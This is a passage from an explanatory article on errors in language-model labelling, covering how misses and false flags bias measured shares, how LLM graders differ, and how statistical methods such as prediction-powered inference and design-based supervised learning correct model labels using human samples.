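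The effect was strongest in the group where remote work was rarest. Employers there had marked 60 of 3,562 jobs as remote. The model found only 16 of those 60 and missed the other 44. It also flagged 10 jobs that employers had not marked as remote. The true gap was 0.42, and the formula for random errors predicts an estimate of 0.25. The actual estimate was 0.14, mainly because the missed jobs paid much more than the ones the model found.

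Farahat used a hand-checked sample of 650 postings to correct the estimated pay gap for the whole collection from 0.086 to about 0.14. By that estimate, the model's labels had understated the gap by nearly 40%. The corrected figure is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.19 includes the uncorrected one. The employers' markings, which cover every posting, are stronger evidence and give a similar gap of 0.150.

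About half of the missed postings contained no information about where the work was done, so no model could have labelled them correctly from the text. These misses affect the estimated pay gap in the same way as misses caused by misreading.

More postings would not have helped here either. When Farahat drew repeated samples of 10,000 postings, fewer than one in ten of the 95% intervals based on the model's labels contained the employers' figure, and at the full sample size, none of the 200 intervals contained it.

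False flags can be a bigger problem than misses. If errors are random and only 3% of jobs are remote, misses do as much damage as false flags only when there are more than 30 misses for every false flag.

### Counting rare content

False flags matter even more when the aim is to count something rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. A language model labels a sample of posts each day, and the share it reports is

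measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose the model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. In a million views, it would give these results:

| True share | Violating views | Found | Wrongly flagged | Measured total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | +90% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 | −0.1% |
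| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 90,900 | −9% |

When violations are rare, nearly all views are of harmless posts, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces about as many flags as the real violations do. Poor recall distorts the measured total much less. If recall fell to 50% at a true share of 0.1%, the measured total would be 1,499, which is still 50% too high. At a true share of 1%, the misses and false flags happen to cancel almost exactly.

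False flags also make changes look smaller than they are. If Pinterest halved violating views from 1,000 to 500 per million, the measured total would fall from 1,899 to about 1,450, a drop of 24% rather than 50%.

Pinterest counts views, so a false flag on a popular post adds far more to the total than one on a post that hardly anyone saw. If the model wrongly flags popular posts more often, an ordinary sample of posts will understate the false-positive rate weighted by views. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on posts drawn in the same way as the main sample, and weight each post by its views.

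Changing the model can also create a false trend. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Gemini's false-positive rate was also 6 points higher than Claude's. These figures come from a test set and would not apply directly to a day's views, but a platform that switched from Claude to Gemini would probably see measured violations rise overnight, even if what people posted had not changed.

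When Pinterest's experts review wrongly flagged content, they usually find that it comes close to breaking the rules. An inflated count of violations may therefore still reflect something users dislike, though it doesn't measure violations as the policy defines them.

### Classifiers trained on a model's labels

To save money, researchers sometimes have a large model label part of a collection and then train a small classifier on those labels to label the rest. Training can remove some random errors because they contain no pattern to learn, but the classifier can learn the pattern in systematic errors. A classifier trained on the labels for the short and long posts could learn to treat length as a sign of politics.

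Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, trained classifiers to find biased wording in news sentences, such as "shockingly". Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters voted on each label, which produced a dataset of 48,330 sentences. The researchers trained one classifier on about 34,000 of these and another of the same design on about 3,000 sentences that experts had labelled. They then tested both on 1,000 other expert-labelled sentences and made small changes to further sentences to see how the labels responded:

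| | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.875 | 0.916 |
| Recall | 0.814 | 0.772 |
| F1 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| Passes when one minority replaces another | 85% | 90% |
| Passes when a pronoun replaces a name | 96% | 97% |
| Passes when loaded words are added to a neutral sentence | 66% | 41% |

A classifier passed the first two of these tests by keeping its label and the last one by changing "neutral" to "biased". The F1 scores are almost equal, but the precision and recall imply that the classifier trained on model labels flagged about 10% more sentences. It was better at noticing loaded words and slightly worse at ignoring irrelevant changes. Someone comparing how newspapers write about Buddhists and Christians could find a difference in bias that comes partly from the classifier, and this risk was higher with the classifier trained on model labels.

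The amount of training data doesn't explain the lower precision. When Horych and colleagues cut the model-labelled training set to about 3,000 sentences, precision fell further, to 0.829, and recall rose to 0.859. However, the test favoured the classifier trained on human labels, because its training sentences came from the same dataset as the test sentences. On a second dataset, both classifiers did poorly, and the one trained on model labels did slightly better overall.

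### Models that grade other models

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. This is a form of annotation with categories such as "correct" and "incorrect", and the counts become the scores people use to compare models.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard exam questions. The graders included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and they received the correct answer along with each question. With different prompts and levels of reasoning, there were 60 versions of the grader in all. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, but it depended heavily on the answer:

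| Agreement among the 60 versions | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 429 | 100% by definition |
| At least 90%, but not unanimous | 124 | about 98% |
| Below 90% | 47 | about 62% |

(The last two accuracy figures are for the shortest prompt.)

Some fall in accuracy was inevitable, because the groups are based on how often the graders agreed and the reference labels for all but the last group came from the graders' majority vote. Even so, 62% is poor for a choice between two labels. A model whose answers are often incomplete or oddly worded will have more of them in the last group, so its score will be less reliable than that of a model that gives plain answers.

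Graders with similar accuracy also differed in leniency, the share of a grader's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by as much as 56 percentage points. At 96.5% accuracy, a grader makes 21 mistakes in 600 answers. Suppose one grader accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, while another accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. They are equally accurate, but they would give the same model scores 3.7 percentage points apart, which could easily change its place in a ranking.

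The size of the errors also depended on the category. In a separate test, the graders rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. For sentiment, only 3% of the versions were off by more than half a point on average, compared with 83% for toxicity. People also agreed less about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 compared with 0.86 for sentiment.

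The style of an answer can affect its grade even when the content is right. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to Korean legal questions and agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It was too strict, with a false-negative rate of 10.8%. Most of the correct answers it rejected gave specific details that the concise official answer lacked. A comparison based on these grades would favour a model that writes briefly over one that is equally correct but more thorough. A developer who trained a model on these grades could teach it to leave out useful detail.

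The effect of text length on a grader's accuracy can vary between datasets. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four graders, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6, on six datasets. On three of them, accuracy generally fell as the graded texts got longer. On another, all four graders did better on fairly short texts than on the shortest or the longest. A developer therefore cannot apply one correction for length to every task, and has to check the grader on short and long answers from the specific task.

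## Checking and correcting model labels

A model's record on other tasks is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from published social science studies, using password-protected data that the model had probably not seen in training. Its median accuracy was 85%, but F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97, and in nine of the tasks precision or recall was below 50%. Two tasks on the same collection of political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81. GPT-4 is old and newer models would probably do better, but researchers still have to compare the model's labels with human ones on their own project. They can then use the same human labels to correct the final results, if they chose the texts for human labeling in the right way.

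### Designing the check

The human-labelled texts should be a random sample of the collection that the model will label. A benchmark or hand-picked set may differ from that collection in its base rate and share of hard cases. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), model labels for psychological risk factors in chatbot responses matched 92.4% of 2,959 labels assigned by one person, and agreement ranged from 83.1% to 98.9% across the factors. Because the risk factors are rare, the researchers chose responses partly to balance the classes. They therefore caution that these figures do not describe accuracy across all responses.

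People should label the sample using the same codebook as the model but without seeing its answers, since someone who sees a plausible label may accept it without much thought. A researcher who uses some texts to improve the prompt needs different ones to score it, because the prompt may fit the first set unusually well. Pangakis and Wolken used 250 texts to find and fix faults in each prompt, and 1,000 others for the final scores.

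The results should include precision and recall for each category, and separate figures for any groups that the study compares, such as short and long posts. Each figure needs enough cases behind it. If the model gets 90% of them right, the 95% confidence interval is:

| Cases | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

In the earlier example of political posts, the labels were 97.2% accurate for short posts and 91.8% for long ones, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. A check of 50 posts of each length would probably not detect this difference, because the margin of error on it would be about 9 points. With 400 of each, the margin would be about 3 points.

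Recall is calculated only from texts that truly belong to the category. If 10% of long posts are political, a researcher needs about 4,000 random long posts to get 400 political ones.

*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how the use of the English verb "consider" has changed, aims for a margin of one percentage point on overall accuracy. The usual formula for a large collection is

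n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

At an accuracy of 96%, this gives about 1,475 texts. The researchers divided their sample among decades and genres in proportion to size. This works for the overall figure but leaves few texts from small genres, so a study that compares genres should sample those more heavily. If the errors are concentrated in one group, the paper recommends relabelling that group with a better prompt and checking it again.

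### Correcting a simple average

With human labels for a random sample, a researcher can measure the model's average error and subtract it. This is the core of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Halterman and Keith set out the steps for estimating the share of texts in a category:

1. Average the model's labels over the whole collection.
2. In the human-labelled sample, average the model's label minus the human label.
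3. Subtract the second number from the first.

Suppose 10% of a million long posts are political, but the model labels 16.2% of them political. People then label a random sample of 500 posts. In a typical sample, 50 posts are political. The model misses 5 of these and wrongly flags 36 of the other 450, so it overestimates the political share by (36 − 5) / 500, or 6.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 16.2% gives the correct share, 10.0%.

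The uncertainty has two sources, because the collection has N texts and the human sample only n:

standard error = √(variance of model labels / N + variance of errors / n)

With a million posts, the first part is negligible. The variance of the errors is 41/500 − 0.062², or 0.078, so the standard error is about 1.25 points and the 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 12.5%.

The human labels alone would also give an estimate of 10.0%, with a standard error of about 1.34 points. Adding the million model labels therefore improves its precision only about as much as adding 75 human labels would. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of non-political posts instead of 8%, subtracting its average error would give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

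Halterman and Keith quote a claim by Baumann and colleagues that "100 human annotations outperform 100K LLM annotations". The claim holds in this example, because 100 human labels have a standard error of 3 points, while 100,000 uncorrected model labels are off by about 6 points.

### When model labels add more

A weight can make the correction more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, in which the weight is λ:

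estimate = λ × (average model label in the collection) + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the sample

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain subtraction, and setting it to 0 uses the human labels alone. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, and the best λ never does worse than the human labels alone. For the long posts, the best λ is 0.54, which lowers the standard error to about 1.0 point.

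The formula improves the estimate by correcting for an unlucky sample. Suppose the model flags 18% of the 500 sampled posts as political but only 16.2% of the whole collection. The sample probably contains too many political posts, so the formula lowers the share found by human labelers by 0.54 × 1.8, or about 1 percentage point.

The benefit depends on how many mistakes the model makes compared with how much the true labels vary. The last two columns show how many human labels would, without any model, be as precise as 500 human labels and a million model labels together:

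| Political posts | Recall | False-positive rate | Plain subtraction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 8% | 575 | 900 |
| 40% | 90% | 8% | 1,360 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 3,200 | 3,400 |

With the best weight and a very large collection, the number in the last column is n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between model and human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses this correlation to plan how many texts people should label. It warns that a small pilot study may overestimate the correlation and leave the researcher with too few human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this planning, with formulas that reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's labels are uninformative.

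*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts label 5–10% of the collection. This is a poor rule for very small or very large collections, because precision depends mainly on the number of human labels rather than the percentage of texts labelled. Labelling 5% would mean only 50 texts in a collection of 1,000, but 50,000 in a collection of a million.

A researcher may prefer to keep adding human labels until the confidence interval is narrow enough. The usual formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so repeated checking makes its intervals unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops.

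### Choosing some texts more often than others

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows some texts a higher chance of selection than others. For an average, it keeps the model's label for every text outside the human sample and changes the labels inside it:

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / chance of selection

Suppose people label one post in 20, and the model has wrongly flagged 20 posts, one of which is in the human sample. That post gets the value 1 + (0 − 1) × 20, or −19, and the other 19 keep the label 1, so the 20 values add up to the correct total of 0. A value of −19 makes no sense as a label for one post, but means and regressions that use these values are right on average. DSL can also use the human labels to train a better predictor, such as one that combines several models' labels.

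The correction works whatever mistakes the model makes, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and none is zero. The researcher can therefore use a more efficient sample than a simple random one. For the million long posts, people could label 250 that the model flagged and 250 that it did not. They would find about 139 political posts in the first group and 3 in the second. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives 16.2% × 139/250 + 83.8% × 3/250, which is again 10.0%. The standard error falls to about 0.77 points, which would take about 1,500 human labels to match with a simple random sample. The interval is only approximate because part of the estimate depends on three posts.

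Baumann and colleagues describe two other ways to concentrate human effort. In one, people label only the texts on which the model is least confident. The other texts have no chance of selection, so the model's confident mistakes go uncorrected. The second method uses another program to predict the model's errors. It draws 10% of the sample uniformly at random, so that every text has some chance of selection, and the rest in proportion to the predictions.

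### Correcting a comparison

Applying one correction to a whole collection leaves errors in comparisons between groups within it. The model's labels overstate the share of posts in the category by 0.8 percentage points for short posts and 6.2 points for long ones. If half the collection is short and half is long, the average error is 3.5 points. Subtracting 3.5 from both estimates gives 7.3% and 12.7%, so the false gap of 5.4 points remains. Correcting each length separately, with 500 human labels for each, gives 10.0% for both. The difference between the two corrected estimates has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

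*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of people who judge texts differently, and assigns more of the human labelling to groups for which the model errs most. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses a model's predictions selectively because their quality is uneven. *Beyond Hard Labels* reports that in corrected regressions, keeping the model's probability for every category, instead of only its top choice, can affect how precise the results are.

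### When the human labels share the fault

PPI and DSL treat the human labels as the truth. Halterman and Keith examined what happens when people apply a codebook perfectly but the codebook is incomplete.

Halterman and Keith imagine three researchers who want to know what share of news articles report a protest. The pessimist trusts only human labels and spends two years on a grant, a codebook and the annotation. The optimist sends every article to a model with the prompt "Classify as protest: yes/no". The pragmatist takes two weeks to write a codebook and a day to label a random sample, spends $10 on model labels and corrects them with prediction-powered inference (PPI). Halterman and Keith recommend the pragmatist's approach, provided the codebook is complete.

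Halterman and Keith's simulation shows why that condition matters. It has 10,000 artificial articles, of which about 14% report a peaceful protest and 5% a violent event. A peaceful protest raises some outcome, such as votes against the government, by 1 point, while a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violence from "protest". The incomplete one does not mention violence, so both the experts and the model count violent events as protests. The model also makes random errors, at a rate the researchers varied. Experts label 1,000 articles, always following their codebook correctly, and DSL combines both sets of labels to estimate the effect of a protest. The researchers repeated this 250 times.

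They report that DSL gave unbiased estimates with the complete codebook, and that these became more precise as the model made fewer errors. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were biased at every model error rate, even near zero. DSL corrects estimates by comparing model labels with human labels, so if both label a riot as a protest, the comparison shows no error to correct.

The published settings imply a very large bias. About 25.7% of the articles that the incomplete codebook counts as protests are about violence, so the estimated effect is 0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5), or −0.54, instead of 1. A researcher would conclude that peaceful protests backfire. (The same arithmetic gives about 1.3 for the complete codebook, slightly too high, because the regression compares protests with a group that includes the violent events.)

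However, the simulation exaggerates the likely harm. Its incomplete codebook counts every violent event as a protest, even those that fail the codebook's other conditions, such as a minimum number of people. If it counted only the violent events that met those conditions, they would make up 5% of the events it counts as protests, and the estimate would be about 0.95. The size of the bias depends on details that Halterman and Keith chose, but their explanation of why correction cannot remove the bias does not depend on those details.

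Two tests have been proposed for whether a codebook is complete. The first is whether it settles every question that experts in the field consider relevant, such as those about violence, minimum size and location. The second is whether two experts who work only from the codebook, without talking to each other, agree almost perfectly. The second test can miss a gap if both experts make the same assumption, for example that riots count, so the first is also needed. Both tests suit categories with one right label per text. For texts that remain ambiguous, ambiguity-aware bounds are better than correcting towards one reading.

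### Several imperfect annotators

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method for cases where trustworthy human labels are unavailable. It instead uses three or more imperfect annotators, which can be models or people.

Three annotators who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns, such as yes-yes-no. The shares of the patterns add up to 100%, so any seven of them determine the eighth. The seven unknowns are the base rate and each annotator's recall and false-positive rate. If the annotators' errors are independent of one another, the seven shares are usually enough to work these out. The researcher also has to assume that at least one annotator says yes more often to true cases than to false ones.

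The method fails when models make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are political, and three models label all of them political but also mislabel the same 60 posts about football club elections as political. Each model then labels 160 posts political and 840 not political. Three perfect annotators would produce the same pattern in a collection with 160 political posts, so the method would estimate a base rate of 16% and no errors.

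Egami and Shin relax the assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among texts with similar measured features, such as length or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content). This helps if all the models do worse on long posts but mislabel different ones. It does not help with the football clubs, because the models all agree within that group too. Since different models' errors are often correlated, the assumption will rarely hold exactly.

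The method did fairly well on real data all the same. Egami and Shin used 1,412 online complaints from China to study whether accusing prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing affected the chance that a complaint was reported upward. The table compares regression coefficients, and shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the value from expert labels when the researchers resampled the data:

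| Labels used | Coefficient | Intervals containing −1.039 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.039 | – |
| One model, uncorrected (three models tried) | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15–57% |
| Three models, new method | −0.844 | 86% |
| Models and 500 expert labels, DSL | −1.279 | 98% |

The new method's intervals were much more reliable than those from one model's labels, but they contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Shared errors may be part of the reason, since two of the three models were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Egami and Shin suggest treating models from one family as a single group, but that would leave only two groups here, and the method needs at least three. They also suggest adding people who label without seeing the other labels, because human errors may differ from those of models.

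A majority vote is not a substitute. In a simulation with political advertisements, intervals from the majority vote of three models contained the true value only 2% of the time, compared with 95% for the new method. With 15 models, the vote still managed only 54%. (The simulated errors were independent by design, which favours the new method.)

A researcher with four or more annotators can partly test the assumption by checking whether different sets of three give the same estimate. But if all the models flag the football clubs, every set gives the same wrong estimate. When the assumption is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting some expert labels, which DSL can then use to correct the new method's estimates.

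### Repeated judgments by one model

Using one model several times is cheaper, but repeated answers are even less independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were right. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same answer, N judgments are worth

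N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Qwen3 32B had a correlation of 0.717 with the standard prompt, so its ten judgments were worth 1.34. Twenty would be worth 1.37, and no number could be worth more than 1.39. On the half of the study with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the value of ten judgments ranged from 1.07 to 1.81 across models and prompts.

A latent class model is a standard way to analyse such data. It treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with the error rates. The usual version assumes that judgments are independent, so ten identical wrong answers count as strong evidence that the answer is right. This version underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for how often a language model accepted wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

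Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation, which generally requires at least five judgments per text. On the balanced dataset, this raised the share of intervals containing the right value to 90%. On a harder one it was 57%. The new version still assumes that the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and its results depend heavily on the size of that gap:

| Acceptance rate for right answers minus rate for wrong ones | Combinations | Average error in estimated share of right answers |
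|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 3 points |

Researchers need some human labels to measure this gap and find out whether the method will work without human labels. The method also cannot detect texts that the model always mislabels. In simulations with a correlation of 0.90, the new version's estimate of the share was as biased as the estimate from a majority vote. Zhang and Martinez advise researchers to use PPI or DSL, which rest on weaker assumptions, if they have a random human-labelled sample and want only the share.

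### Cheap signs of error

Repeated runs, the model's stated confidence and disagreement between models can help identify doubtful labels. None of them reliably reveals a mistake that a model makes confidently every time, or that all the models share.

Pangakis and Wolken ran GPT-4 at least five times on each text. About 85% of the labels never changed, and these were 19.4% more accurate than the rest. Agreement between repeated runs was also a useful sign of accuracy for the stronger models in the ethnographic study, but not for the small ones. For example, a researcher might have 850 stable labels, of which 90% are right, and 150 unstable ones, of which 70% are right. The unstable labels would be wrong three times as often, but checking all of them by hand would fix only 45 of the 130 errors.

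A model can give the same label every time and still be wrong. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, had 14 models read 1,350 financial news articles five times each and predict whether the news would help or hurt the company's share price the next day. Most models gave the same answer all five times for about 90% or more of the articles. They matched a news service's sentiment labels 76–88% of the time, but those labels came from keywords in headlines and subtitles. No model predicted the actual change in share price better than chance. Averaging several answers may not help much either. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found only modest gains from repeated samples of one model when the task was to estimate how groups of people would judge a text.

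Measuring a model's confidence takes even less compute, since it needs only one run. Confidence would be very useful if it were well calibrated, so that, for example, labels with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, but Halterman and Keith describe calibration as an open problem. When Zhang and Martinez asked models to rate the difficulty of each question, the ratings correlated with the models' errors at only 0.18 to 0.31. For four of the six models they could compare, the ratings explained less than 15% of the extra variation in errors between questions.

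Comparing labels from different models can reveal habits peculiar to one model, which rerunning that model cannot do. The comparison can't show whether the three models were right to flag the football clubs, because all three agreed.

These signals can also help researchers choose which texts people should label, though the benefit may be small. In the example with 1,000 labels, a proportional sample of 100 would include 15 unstable labels. The best allocation for estimating overall accuracy would include 21 and narrow the confidence interval by less than 2%.
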